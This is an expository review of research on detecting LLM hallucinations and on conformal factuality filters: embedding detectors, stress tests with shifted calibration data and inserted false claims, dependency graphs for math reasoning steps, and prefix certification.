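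Embeddings alone can work on this data too. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tested them on 10,000 HaluEval questions. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings, reached an AUROC of 0.941. A second score, which compares the answer's distance from the question with its distance from the source, reached 0.823 with an encoder from the same BGE family as Sinha's. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 95% of hallucinations would mean flagging many faithful answers but far from all of them, about 29% with cosine similarity and 63% with the second score.

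### Synthetic and natural errors

Marín doesn't regard 0.941 as evidence that embeddings detect falsehood, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers under instructions to deceive, and a detector may be picking up traces of those instructions. To test this, Marín asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory and matched the lengths of the true and false answers. Four encoders then compared the answers in each pair. Their accuracy was 88–97% on HaluEval pairs but only 69–78% on pairs with a human-written false answer. Guessing would give 50%. An entailment model had an AUROC of 0.536 on the human answers, barely better than chance. All the human-written false answers came from one person, so the exact rates may not generalize.

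*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts test data by how the errors arose. Natural errors occur when a model does its ordinary task. Semi-natural errors are genuine mistakes made in a setting that makes them more likely, such as one that withholds a document the model needs. Synthetic errors are written or inserted on purpose. *Mycelium* classes HaluEval as synthetic and RAGTruth as natural, and warns that results on synthetic data may not carry over to natural errors.

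By this classification, Sinha's false positive rates of 0% and 100% both come from synthetic errors, one set easy and the other selected to be hard. The tests on errors that models made in ordinary use gave 88% and 50%, so the results don't show that false positives rise as errors become more realistic. They also don't support Sinha's theory that training on human preferences makes hallucinations harder to detect. ChatGPT's errors in HaluEval were plausible because ChatGPT was prompted to make them plausible, and Sinha didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

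Synthetic tests can still be useful. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) measured how well models locate errors in image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 score of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, but the models ranked in much the same order on both. A synthetic test may show which detector is better while greatly overstating how well it works. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on synthetic errors in scientific peer reviews caught all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250 false alarms.

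Length can reveal which answers are hallucinated in newer data as well. In the financial question-answering set that *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors, and that models' own wrong answers also tend to be longer. Length can therefore help detect hallucinations in natural data, but a detector that relies on it may fail on short errors or when a user asks for brief replies.

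### Is the limit fundamental?

Embeddings are likely to miss some errors because encoders learn to place texts close together when they share topics and wording, whether or not the texts are true. For a question about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible city names, so their embeddings relate to the question in much the same way. Marín tested such cases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.365 and entailment 0.311, so both tended to rank false answers above true ones. These tests provided no source document, which makes them harder than Sinha's task.

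Still, Marín presents the claim that such answers cannot be separated as a working hypothesis and does not formally prove it. A classifier trained directly on the embeddings reached 0.731 on TruthfulQA, though Marín attributes this to differences in style between the true and false answers.

"Fundamental" would mean that no detector using embeddings could do much better. Sinha tested fixed distances and a weighted sum of three scores, but did not train a classifier on the embeddings themselves. In the revised version, Sinha also infers that no boundary could separate the two kinds of answer, because they overlap in a two-dimensional plot. But the plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, so groups that overlap in it may be separable in the full space.

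On RAGTruth, Sinha's off-the-shelf scores flagged most faithful answers when the threshold was set to catch 95% of hallucinations, so this detector would be of little use there. Neither the perfect result on swapped answers nor a respectable AUROC predicted that failure. The 100% false positive rate on HaluEval shouldn't count as a measured limit of embeddings until someone checks the direction of the score and repeats the test with answers of equal length.

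## Answers with retrieved sources: empty outputs and shifted data

Sinha's detector compared whole answers with retrieved documents, but a claim filter can use such documents to score each claim separately. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search supplies the documents that the model answers from. This should help a filter because the model makes fewer mistakes and the scorer can check each claim against the documents.

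In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Yi Chen, Daiwei Chen and colleagues tested how much of an answer remains after filtering under these conditions, and what happens when the calibration data no longer match the answers. They assumed that the search always finds a relevant and accurate reference text, so their results leave out the errors of real search engines.

OpenAI's gpt-5-nano labelled a claim true if the reference supported it, and false if the reference did not or the case was ambiguous. To check the labels, two graduate students independently judged 200 claims from biographies. Its labels matched one student's judgments on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The model is therefore about as reliable as one student, but a person would dispute roughly one label in four. The annotators in the original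 *FActScore* study agreed far more often, on 88% to 96% of claims.

### What an empty answer scores

The usual measure of a filter is empirical factuality, the share of filtered answers that contain no false claim. An empty answer passes. Chen and colleagues therefore report other measures alongside it:

- Power is the share of true claims that the filter keeps (retention, counting true claims only).
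- The non-empty rate is the share of answers that still contain at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is empirical factuality among the non-empty answers.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of filtered answers with enough correct information for a reader to infer the answer to the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the number of filtered answers that pass this last test, divided by the number of unfiltered answers that pass it. Answers that were inadequate from the start don't count against the filter.

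The table shows five invented answers to five questions.

| Answer | Before filtering | Enough to answer the question? | After filtering | Enough to answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 true | yes | 3 true | yes |
| 2 | 3 true, 1 false | yes | 1 true | no |
| 3 | 3 true, 2 false | yes | empty | no |
| 4 | 2 true, 2 false | no | empty | no |
| 5 | 4 true, 1 false | yes | 2 true, 1 false | yes |

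Four of the five filtered answers contain no false claim, so empirical factuality is 80%. But the filter kept only six of the sixteen true claims, so its power is 38%. Three of the five answers are non-empty, a rate of 60%, and two of those three contain no false claim, so non-vacuous factuality is 67%. Sufficient correctness is 40%, and the conditional version is 50% (two of four).

Answer 2 could be the Donovan Mitchell answer after a stricter filter removed every claim except that he is a person. It is true and not empty, but useless to someone asking about the draft. Only the two measures of sufficient correctness detect this. Answer 5 passes both even though it still contains a false claim, so no single measure detects both useless answers and false claims.

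Conditional sufficient correctness can't be lower than the plain version, because the two measures have the same numerator and the conditional one's denominator is no larger. Chen and colleagues found that it matched or exceeded the plain version throughout, and they take this as a sign that the filter preserves useful content, but that result follows from the definitions. Only the size of the gap is informative. The gap was wider on mathematics and Natural Questions than on biographies, which suggests that more of the unfiltered answers were inadequate on those two datasets.

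### Which scorers keep the most

The experiments used biographies from *FActScore*, 1,050 problems from MATH and 1,000 queries from Natural Questions. In most comparisons of scorers, gpt-5-nano wrote the answers. The scorers came from thirteen open models in four families (Llama 3, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), with 135 million to 120 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of claim score. For prompted confidence, a language model reads the question, the reference and the claim, and rates how well the reference supports the claim. For entailment, a much smaller model, DeBERTa or RoBERTa, estimates the probability that the reference entails the claim.

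They tried all sixteen combinations of four choices in the confidence prompt. Asking for a number from 0 to 1 reliably worked better than asking for yes or no, and combining several responses also consistently helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or to quote its evidence helped only in some cases.

A yes/no score does badly partly because it has only two values, so the filter can't raise its threshold slightly. Suppose a scorer answers yes for 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In the earlier example of ten-claim answers with 80% of claims true, the filter can let through at most 5.2% of false claims under a 90% guarantee. It would have to discard nearly half of the "yes" claims at random, keeping only about half of all true claims. A numerical score can separate a confident yes from a doubtful one, and so can the average of several yes/no responses.

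Giving the scorer the reference raised power for all four models that Chen and colleagues checked, though the gain was smaller for SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest of the four. Larger scorers weren't always better. Llama models improved with size, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes did better than larger ones, and gpt-oss-120b didn't consistently beat gpt-oss-20b. Comparing a short claim with a text that contains the evidence may depend less on model size than recalling the facts would.

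On biographies, entailment scores matched or exceeded prompted confidence. On mathematics, the two were close in factuality, but prompted confidence had higher power and left fewer answers empty. The paper's results therefore don't fully support its conclusion that entailment scorers "consistently outperform" prompted ones. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* also has mixed results. Prompted confidence with a reference generally had the highest power, while entailment let through the fewest false claims after the researchers inserted hallucinations.

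The references for MATH may explain the difference between the datasets. A language model wrote them, with instructions to state the definitions, theorems and formulas that a problem requires but not to solve it. Such a reference doesn't include the fact that a particular sum is 40, so a scorer has to do the calculation. The confidence prompt included an instruction to do this, whereas an entailment model only classifies a pair of texts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* reports a similar weakness in tests on summaries. It uses a simple classifier to separate cases that can be settled from surface features from those that need more reasoning, and every metric tested did substantially worse on the second group.

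None of the scorers solved the main problem. At strict targets, all of them had low power on biographies, even with a perfect reference.

### Is entailment a hundred times cheaper?

Chen and colleagues say that DeBERTa needs less than a hundredth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b does. But their estimates for a single call are 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, which is 29 times as many. For RoBERTa, the ratio is only 9.

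Repeated sampling could account for the rest. If the confidence score combines four responses per claim, the ratio for DeBERTa rises to about 118. The estimates also assume that every model reads 1,000 tokens and writes another 1,000, but an entailment model writes nothing. Counting only the tokens it reads would roughly halve its estimated compute, and two responses per claim would then be enough for a hundredfold saving. That saving is therefore plausible for the whole scoring step with DeBERTa, but the estimates don't support it for a single call. With RoBERTa, the same saving would take twelve responses per claim, or six if only the tokens it reads count.

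The saving matters because the scorer has to run on every claim in every answer. The system still has to write the answer and split it into claims.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

The first stress test changed the source of the calibration data. One filter's threshold was set using fifty GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand. The other's was set using fifty examples from the open model whose answers it would filter. Mohri and Hashimoto had warned that the guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically. This test changed the model that answered the questions but kept the same kinds of question.

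The theorem applies when the examples match. With the GPT-4 examples, factuality could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and it fell furthest on mathematics. Some entailment scorers stayed on target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they lost much of their power. They were less robust when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers, so entailment scoring did not reliably keep factuality on target.

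A filter can fail in this way even if its scores work just as well on the new model. Suppose that 90% of GPT-4's claims are true and each answer has ten claims. A 90% guarantee then allows 10.5% of false claims to pass. If only 70% of the new model's claims are true, the same threshold lets through three times as many false claims per answer, and only 73% of filtered answers are free of false claims. That share falls further if the new model's mistakes also receive higher scores. With a more accurate model, the filter would delete more than it needed to.

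The comparison changed the way claims were checked as well as the model. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, while gpt-5-nano checked them against the reference, so a true claim missing from the reference could count as correct in calibration and false in the test. Each dataset also had only one set of GPT-4 examples, and as calculated earlier, about 43% of calibration sets of this size leave true coverage below 90% even without any shift. Small shortfalls are therefore weak evidence that the shift lowered coverage, although the drop on mathematics was significant.

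Scores can also shift when the model stays the same but its settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied changes made after calibration, such as to temperature or quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). When the settings matched those used in calibration, coverage averaged 0.902 across eight small models, against a target of 0.90. That result no longer applies when a change of settings alters the distribution of scores, so someone who calibrates a filter on a full-precision model and then deploys a compressed version should calibrate again.

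### Inserted false claims

For the second stress test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with false ones, which they call distractors. They gave gpt-5-nano the question, the reference and a true claim, and had it write a plausible false alternative. They then used a second prompt to check whether a language model might produce such a claim by itself. If not, gpt-5-nano generated another.

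One example in the instructions replaces the claim that Gustave Eiffel designed the Eiffel Tower with the claim that Stephen Sauvestre did. Sauvestre was an architect who worked on the tower's design, so the new claim is "false" only in that the reference doesn't support it.

The filter kept the threshold set on clean calibration data while the share of replaced claims rose from zero to 10%, 25% and 50%. On biographies, factuality fell sharply for all three models tested. On mathematics, it dropped quickly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number can create a convincing false step.

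The share of clean answers will inevitably fall somewhat, because the test answers contain more false claims than the calibration answers did. In the ten-claim example, if 80% of claims are true at first and inserted claims score no higher than the model's own mistakes, a filter calibrated to give 90% clean answers would give 86%, 81% and 73% at the three replacement rates. Any further fall would mean that inserted claims score higher than the model's own mistakes.

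Chen and colleagues then added distractors to the calibration data too, keeping the test rate at 25%. Calibrating with 10% distractors left factuality well below the target. Calibrating with 25% or 50% restored it, but many more answers came out empty. The non-empty rate fell most steeply on mathematics.

This second result is more informative about the scores than the first. In the ten-claim example, calibrating with 25% distractors lowers the allowed share of false claims from 5.2% to 2.6%. A score with an AUROC of 0.9 would then retain 45% of true claims instead of 58%, and only about 4% of answers would be empty. The steep rise in empty answers therefore suggests that the scores barely separated the distractors from true claims.

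The distractors are synthetic errors selected to be convincing, so they don't show how often a deployed filter would fail. They are more like an attack, or like unusually persuasive mistakes from a new model. Calibrating for them also requires knowing how common they will be, which nobody would know in advance.

Other methods try to adjust to a shift as it happens. *CoFact* estimates how much more common each kind of prompt is now than it was in the calibration data, and weights the calibration examples accordingly. If medical questions double as a share of the traffic, medical examples count for more in setting the threshold. *Beyond Reactivity* instead keeps changing the filter's target error level as new queries arrive. Reweighting prompts helps with a change in what people ask, but it can't by itself correct for a change in the model, because the old examples contain the old model's mistakes,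 whatever their weight.

### Conformal-RAG

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) reported a much better result in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*. Their method, Conformal-RAG, scores a claim by similarity instead of entailment. For each retrieved document, it multiplies the document's cosine similarity to the question by its cosine similarity to the claim. The claim's score is the highest product, or zero if all the products are negative.

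Suppose one document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.6 to the claim, for a product of 0.48. Another has a similarity of only 0.3 to the question but 0.9 to the claim, for a product of 0.27. The claim's score is the larger product, 0.48.

GPT-4o wrote the answers, split them into claims, and labelled each claim using a reference answer and the retrieved documents. On *FActScore* biographies, Conformal-RAG and a filter using a language model's own confidence both met a target of 85%, but Conformal-RAG removed only 8.9% of all claims, compared with 86.8% for the other filter. The share of claims kept therefore rises from 13% to 91%, which doesn't match the paper's reported figure of "up to 60%" more claims kept.

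Better answers may explain much of this gain. Feng and colleagues note that at lower targets the filter can keep nearly all claims, because a model given documents makes few false claims. If about 84% of the unfiltered biographies contained no false claims, even a random score could reach the 85% target by deleting only 9% of claims. The 8.9% figure is therefore not evidence that similarity separates true claims from false ones.

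The score also measures relevance as much as truth. In one medical example, the question was how soon a person can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The answer included the claim that no exact waiting time is specified, which Feng and colleagues consider factual. The filter removed it because it scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target. They count such deletions as a benefit because the claim doesn't address the question. A patient might disagree, since the lack of a fixed time is part of the answer.

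Using the retrieved documents for both scoring and labelling creates another risk. If the search returns a page with an error, a claim copied from that page gets a high score, and GPT-4o may also label it factual.

To get guarantees for each group, Feng and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each dataset. On the five medical datasets, this approximately met the target in every group.

### The same score on harder questions

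In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the Conformal-RAG score on questions that may need several searches, where each new query depends on what the previous search found. They used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on sixty questions from each of HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each model also labelled the claims in its own answers.

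Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, that share rose to between 96% and 97%, but only 10% to 51% of answers still contained any claims. The filter kept 4% to 31% of all claims.

GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions show how a filter can meet its guarantee without making the remaining answers more reliable.

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers that are fully supported |
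|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 45% | 87% | 70% |
| 85% | 46% | 30% | 89% | 74% |
| 90% | 32% | 20% | 88% | 74% |
| 92.5% | 21% | 12% | 87% | 73% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% | 82% | 72% |

Factuality rose from about 81% at the first target to 96% at the last when empty answers were counted as correct, but it barely changed among non-empty answers. The share of supported claims fell at the strictest target, so the claims with the highest scores were false more often than those just below them. An average of three non-empty answers per test set is too few to measure this precisely, but the pattern is consistent with a few high-scoring false claims making the filter ineffective.

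On TriviaQA, the same model and score did much better. With a 95% target, 48% of answers were non-empty, and 95% of those were fully supported, up from 81% at the 80% target. Rehman and Yeh found a similar difference between these datasets when GPT-6 Luna chose its own searches. At the 95% target, 51% of its TriviaQA answers were non-empty, compared with 17% for Natural Questions. Of the non-empty answers, 96% were fully supported on TriviaQA and 89% on Natural Questions.

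The strictest target leaves especially many answers empty because the calibration sets are small. With thirty calibration answers, the threshold for 95% is the highest of the thirty scores. In the table, moving from 92.5% to 95% halves the number of non-empty answers.

In one experiment, with a single search on HotpotQA, 62% of Llama's unfiltered answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, filtering with a random score could raise that share to 90% while keeping between 22% and 25% of claims, depending on the number of claims per answer. The similarity score kept 41%. At the 95% target, where measured factuality was 96%, a random score would keep 8% or 9% of claims, and the similarity score kept 11%. The similarity score was informative overall, but hardly at all at the end of the ROC curve that the strictest filter uses.

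### Why entailment failed in one study and not the other

Chen and colleagues found entailment competitive on biographies, but they were comparing it with other scorers, all of which had low power at strict targets. Their result is therefore closer than it seems to Sinha's on HaluEval, where the counterpart of power is the share of faithful answers that the detector doesn't flag. That share was zero for the basic entailment score and 43% for the stronger ensemble of entailment models.

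The two thresholds also have different targets. Sinha's detector must catch 95% of hallucinated answers, however rare they are. A claim filter only has to limit how many filtered answers contain an error, which gets easier as the model improves. If 4% of a model's claims are false when it has a good reference, ten-claim answers can reach 90% factuality even if 26% of the false claims pass the filter. The same entailment model could then keep many more true claims than at Sinha's threshold.

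Splitting answers into claims helps as well. In Sinha's first version, an answer's entailment score depends on its least supported sentence. Suppose an entailment model wrongly gives a low score to one supported sentence in twenty. A detector that flags an answer if any sentence scores low would flag 23% of faithful five-sentence answers, whereas a claim filter would delete only 5% of their sentences. This can't explain much if Sinha used HaluEval's short question-answering replies, which rarely contain more than one sentence.

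The wording of the claims may matter more for those replies. Chen and colleagues told the model to split biographies into self-contained statements that name their subjects and avoid pronouns. Such statements resemble the text that entailment models are trained on, while the fragments in HaluEval resemble it much less.

The false statements also differed. Most of those in the biographies were mistakes gpt-5-nano made while working from an accurate text, whereas ChatGPT wrote the false statements in HaluEval to be plausible but wrong. The two studies largely agree on this second kind of error, since Chen and colleagues' filters also failed when they inserted false claims written in a similar way.

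Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, and the possible reversal of Sinha's score is still unresolved, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

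## Mathematical reasoning: when claims depend on one another

The filters described so far keep or delete each claim without regard to the others. This works for a biography, because a reader can understand where someone was born without knowing when. But the steps of a mathematical solution build on one another, so deleting one can leave later ones without support.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question that GPT-4 got wrong. The task is to find p + q, given that a straight line passes through (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q). The table shows GPT-4's eight steps with invented confidence scores.

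| Step | Depends on | Truth | Confidence | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | – | true | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | – | true | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 | true | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 4. So p = 8 | 3 | true | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | – | true | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 | true | 0.75 | 0.63 |
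| 7. So q = −16.5 | 6 | false | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 | 4, 7 | false | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In step 7, GPT-4 forgot to subtract 5. The correct value of q is −21.5, and the total is −13.5.

At a threshold of 0.70, a filter that treats claims separately deletes steps 2, 7 and 8. The five remaining steps are all true, so the answer counts as factual. But step 3 sets "these" equal although the second expression is missing, the reader can't check where p = 8 comes from, and the solution has no final answer. In the published example, this kind of filter likewise deleted step 2 along with the two false steps.

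### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted knowledge. What counts as accepted depends on the question. For example, someone solving a problem can normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the problem is to prove it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues don't define "deducible", because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be to a schoolchild. They rely on human annotators to judge it. A true and well-supported claim meets the definition even if it is irrelevant to the question.

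They have GPT-4o read the finished solution and draw a graph of which claims depend on which, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that follow from it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it depends on, directly or indirectly, and its descendants are all the claims that depend on it. Here the ancestors of step 4 are steps 1, 2 and 3. The filter then works as follows.

1. Give each claim a confidence score. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, based on five more answers from GPT-4.
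2. For each possible threshold, select the claims that score at or above it.
3. Delete every selected claim that has an ancestor missing. The rest is the candidate for that threshold. A solution with eight claims has at most nine different candidates, including the empty one.
4. For each calibration solution, find the lowest threshold above which every candidate is coherently factual.
5. Set the filter's threshold from these numbers by the usual rank rule. For a new solution, return the candidate at that threshold.

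(The paper uses risk scores, where high numbers are bad, so its inequalities run the other way.)

At a threshold of 0.70, the graph filter returns only steps 1, 5 and 6. Because step 2 is missing, it deletes steps 3 and 4, which the one-by-one filter kept. The result is shorter, but a reader can follow it and finish the calculation for q.

The graph can also preserve more claims by allowing a lower threshold. Suppose GPT-4 repeats the wrong total of −8.5 in every new answer, so that step 8 scores 0.90 instead of 0.42. A filter that judges claims one by one would need a threshold above 0.90 to remove step 8, and would delete nearly everything else. With the graph, the filter keeps step 8 only if it also keeps step 7, so any threshold above 0.60 removes both. The graph therefore partly corrects for the fact that the frequency score can't distinguish a repeated mistake from a fact.

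Rubin-Toles and colleagues also use the graph to adjust the scores, averaging each claim's score with the median score of its descendants. The last column of the table shows the results. Step 2's score rises from 0.56 to 0.68 because later steps that rely on it score well, and step 7's falls to 0.51. Any threshold between 0.51 and 0.63 now keeps all six true steps and removes both false ones. With the original scores, any threshold that removes step 7 keeps at most steps 1, 5 and 6.

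The graph filter therefore still depends on an informative score. The graph adds a second source of information, but only where claims have a logical order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for *FActScore* biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained cycles.

### When the model draws the graph badly

The lower bound of the guarantee, that the output is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α, assumes only exchangeability. It holds for any graph, provided that someone judges the candidates directly. If GPT-4o omitted the arrow from step 2 to step 3, the filter would produce a candidate with steps 3 and 4 but not step 2. An annotator would mark this candidate as incoherent, and calibration would raise the threshold. An unnecessary arrow makes the filter delete claims even when the claims they actually depend on remain. Both errors shorten the output,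 but the guarantee still holds.

The upper bound, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), does require good graphs, meaning that any set of claims that includes all its ancestors must either be coherent in every order the graph allows or be impossible to make coherent by adding more claims. The proof also assumes that every solution contains an error, although the bound holds approximately if the share of solutions with errors exceeds α.

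Judging every candidate is laborious, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also had annotators judge each claim just once, assuming that all its ancestors in the graph were true. With these labels, calibration may not detect a missing arrow, and the guarantee covers only agreement with the graph. On MATH, they calibrated with these labels and tested with direct human judgements of whole candidates, and both bounds held. On FELM, a set of reasoning problems in words, they had only the claim-by-claim labels.

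They checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand and found all ten valid, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as low as about 70%. Only four of ten graphs by the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were valid. The filter still seemed to work with Llama's graphs, but that test used the labels that take less work to produce for both calibration and evaluation, so it couldn't show the effect of missing arrows. GPT-4o also did poorly on long solutions, where readers most need help.

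In a comparison on ten problems, GPT-4o's graphs kept more claims than ideal graphs drawn by hand. GPT-4o often connects false claims to each other, which the definition doesn't require. These extra arrows lead the filter to remove true conclusions that come from a false step, like the statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0 in Mohri and Hashimoto's example.

### How many claims the graph filter keeps

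The main experiment reused GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. The graph filter kept close to 80% of all claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of claims at 85%. At very strict levels, the version with adjusted scores still kept at least 40%. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had reached roughly 90% factuality while removing about a tenth of the claims, but under the weaker definition that ignores support. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues judged that filter by coherent factuality, it missed its targets and kept fewer claims than the graph filter at the same measured level.

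They also tried applying the one-by-one filter and then deleting every claim whose support had been removed. This produced coherent answers but deleted more claims than the target required. Replacing the graph with a simple chain, in which each step depends on all the earlier ones, kept fewer claims on MATH at most error levels. The chain did better on FELM, whose solutions may be closer to a single line of argument.

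About 28% of the unfiltered MATH solutions contained an error. A system that withheld whole solutions at random would have to withhold 64% of them to bring that down to 10%, so it would keep about 36% of the claims. The filter kept nearly 80%, which shows that the scores and graph were informative. But the experiment had only fifty solutions, so these percentages are rough.

Coherent filtering made the answers easier to build on. When the researchers gave the filtered steps back to the model and asked it to finish, the error rate fell from 28% to between 10% and 14%, depending on α. With steps from the one-by-one filter, it fell only to between 17% and 26%. Coherence didn't make the answers more complete, however. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer with either filter.

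Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, later found that with the frequency score, the graph filter removed up to 60% of true claims when α was below 0.1. They adapted Cherian and colleagues' method of training through the threshold so that it worked with the graph, and trained a simple classifier to combine several features of each claim. At test time they used the learned score in the original filter, so the guarantee was the same. With this score, the filter kept up to 141% more claims on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM, so a large part of the loss at strict targets came from the frequency score.

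### Sampling whole answers

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the graph filter as selection from a fixed graph and proposes controlling errors while the model writes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* also avoids deleting claims, but it does so by choosing among complete answers.

In this method, a scorer rates each claim from 0 to 1 on the assumption that all earlier claims are correct, and the answer's score is the product of these ratings. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, but if one drops to 0.6, the product is 0.55. If the ratings were perfectly calibrated probabilities, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct, and a threshold of 1 − α would be enough. Real ratings aren't perfectly calibrated, so the threshold τ has to come from labelled data. The product also falls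 as answers get longer, and twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67.

The sampler draws 20 answers to a prompt and discards those that score below τ. It gives each surviving answer a weight of 0.9/20, or 0.045, and adds a refusal with a weight of 0.1. It then picks one option at random in proportion to the weights. The chance of a refusal is 10% if all 20 answers survive, 22% (0.1/0.46) if eight survive, and 100% if none do.

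Suppose that two of the eight survivors contain a false claim. The chance of returning a false answer to this prompt is then 0.09/0.46, or about 20%. Raising τ slightly might remove a correct answer and push the risk up to 22%. To deal with such reversals, calibration assigns each prompt the highest risk at τ or any stricter threshold. Writing this as H̄ᵢ(τ), it chooses the lowest τ for which

(H̄₁(τ) + … + H̄ₙ(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

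The probability that the returned answer contains a false claim is then at most α, on average over prompts. This holds for any scorer, as long as the system also draws 20 answers for each new prompt and chooses among them in the same way. If it keeps drawing until an answer passes, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration answers per prompt grows.

The method takes a lot of computation. In the MATH experiment, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 20 solutions to each of 500 problems. GPT-4o scored and GPT-5.4 labelled the steps in all 10,000 solutions. Each new question also requires 20 scored answers, compared with six for the frequency score.

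On MATH, GPT-5.4 judged whether each output reached the right final answer. One-by-one filtering left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The sampler's success rate fell more slowly, and the share of complete solutions among the answers it returned rose with the target. The experiment didn't include the graph filter, so it isn't clear whether the sampler or the graph filter handles dependent steps better.

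The sampler did less well on biographies. GPT-5.4 rated its answers as more complete and helpful than the one-by-one filter's when refusals were excluded, but the filter scored higher when they were included. The answers the sampler did give were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim, because a model that knows little about a person may not produce any correct biography in 20 attempts.

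Sampling still needs an informative score. If three quarters of a model's solutions are free of errors and the scores are random, the share is the same among solutions that pass the threshold, and reaching 90%, with refusals counted as error-free, requires refusing 60% of the time. With a good score, sampling can replace a faulty solution with a complete correct one, which deletion can't do. The score doesn't have to identify the wrong step, only which solutions are more likely to be right.

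### Certifying the steps before the first error

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Its method, CROP, goes through a solution's steps in order and stops before the first one whose estimated risk of error exceeds a threshold. It returns the steps up to that point, called the prefix, and passes the rest on for review or repair.

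Every step in a prefix comes with all the earlier steps it might depend on, so CROP doesn't need a graph. CROP is essentially the chain version of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter, and has the same weakness. In the algebra example, a confidence threshold of 0.70 would stop CROP after step 1, because step 2 scores 0.56. The graph filter could also keep steps 5 and 6, which don't depend on step 2.

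Calibration takes the highest risk threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration prefixes containing an error)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, supplied about 264 calibration solutions, so α = 0.05 allowed up to twelve of their prefixes to contain an error. The probability that a new prefix contains a labelled error is at most 5%, again on average and not for each solution. Labelling only requires finding the first error in each solution, which is less work than judging every candidate in a graph.

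Cheung and colleagues included a random score in their tests, which makes it easy to see how much a real score contributes. The table gives the average share of all steps kept at α = 0.05. Surface features are simple properties of a step, such as its length, position and punctuation. The process reward model is a language model trained to judge individual steps. The last column combines its score with surface features and signals from inside another model.

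| Dataset | Random score | Surface features | Process reward model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| GSM8K | 27.2% | 39.8% | 81.7% | 63.1% |
| ProcessBench | 9.8% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 42.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 2.5% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| PRMBench | 8.7% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| PRM800K | 20.5% | 89.0% | 67.2% | 89.5% |

The error rate was between 4% and 5.5% in all but two of these cases, so the random score met the 5% target about as well as the others, but only by removing much of the text. About 8.3% of the arithmetic solutions contained an error. Withholding whole solutions at random until only 5% of the original set were both wrong and still shown would keep 60% of them, close to the 62% in the table. For GSM8K, where about 21% of solutions contained an error, the same calculation gives 24%, against a measured 27%. With a random score,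 CROP therefore keeps almost no more than random refusal would.

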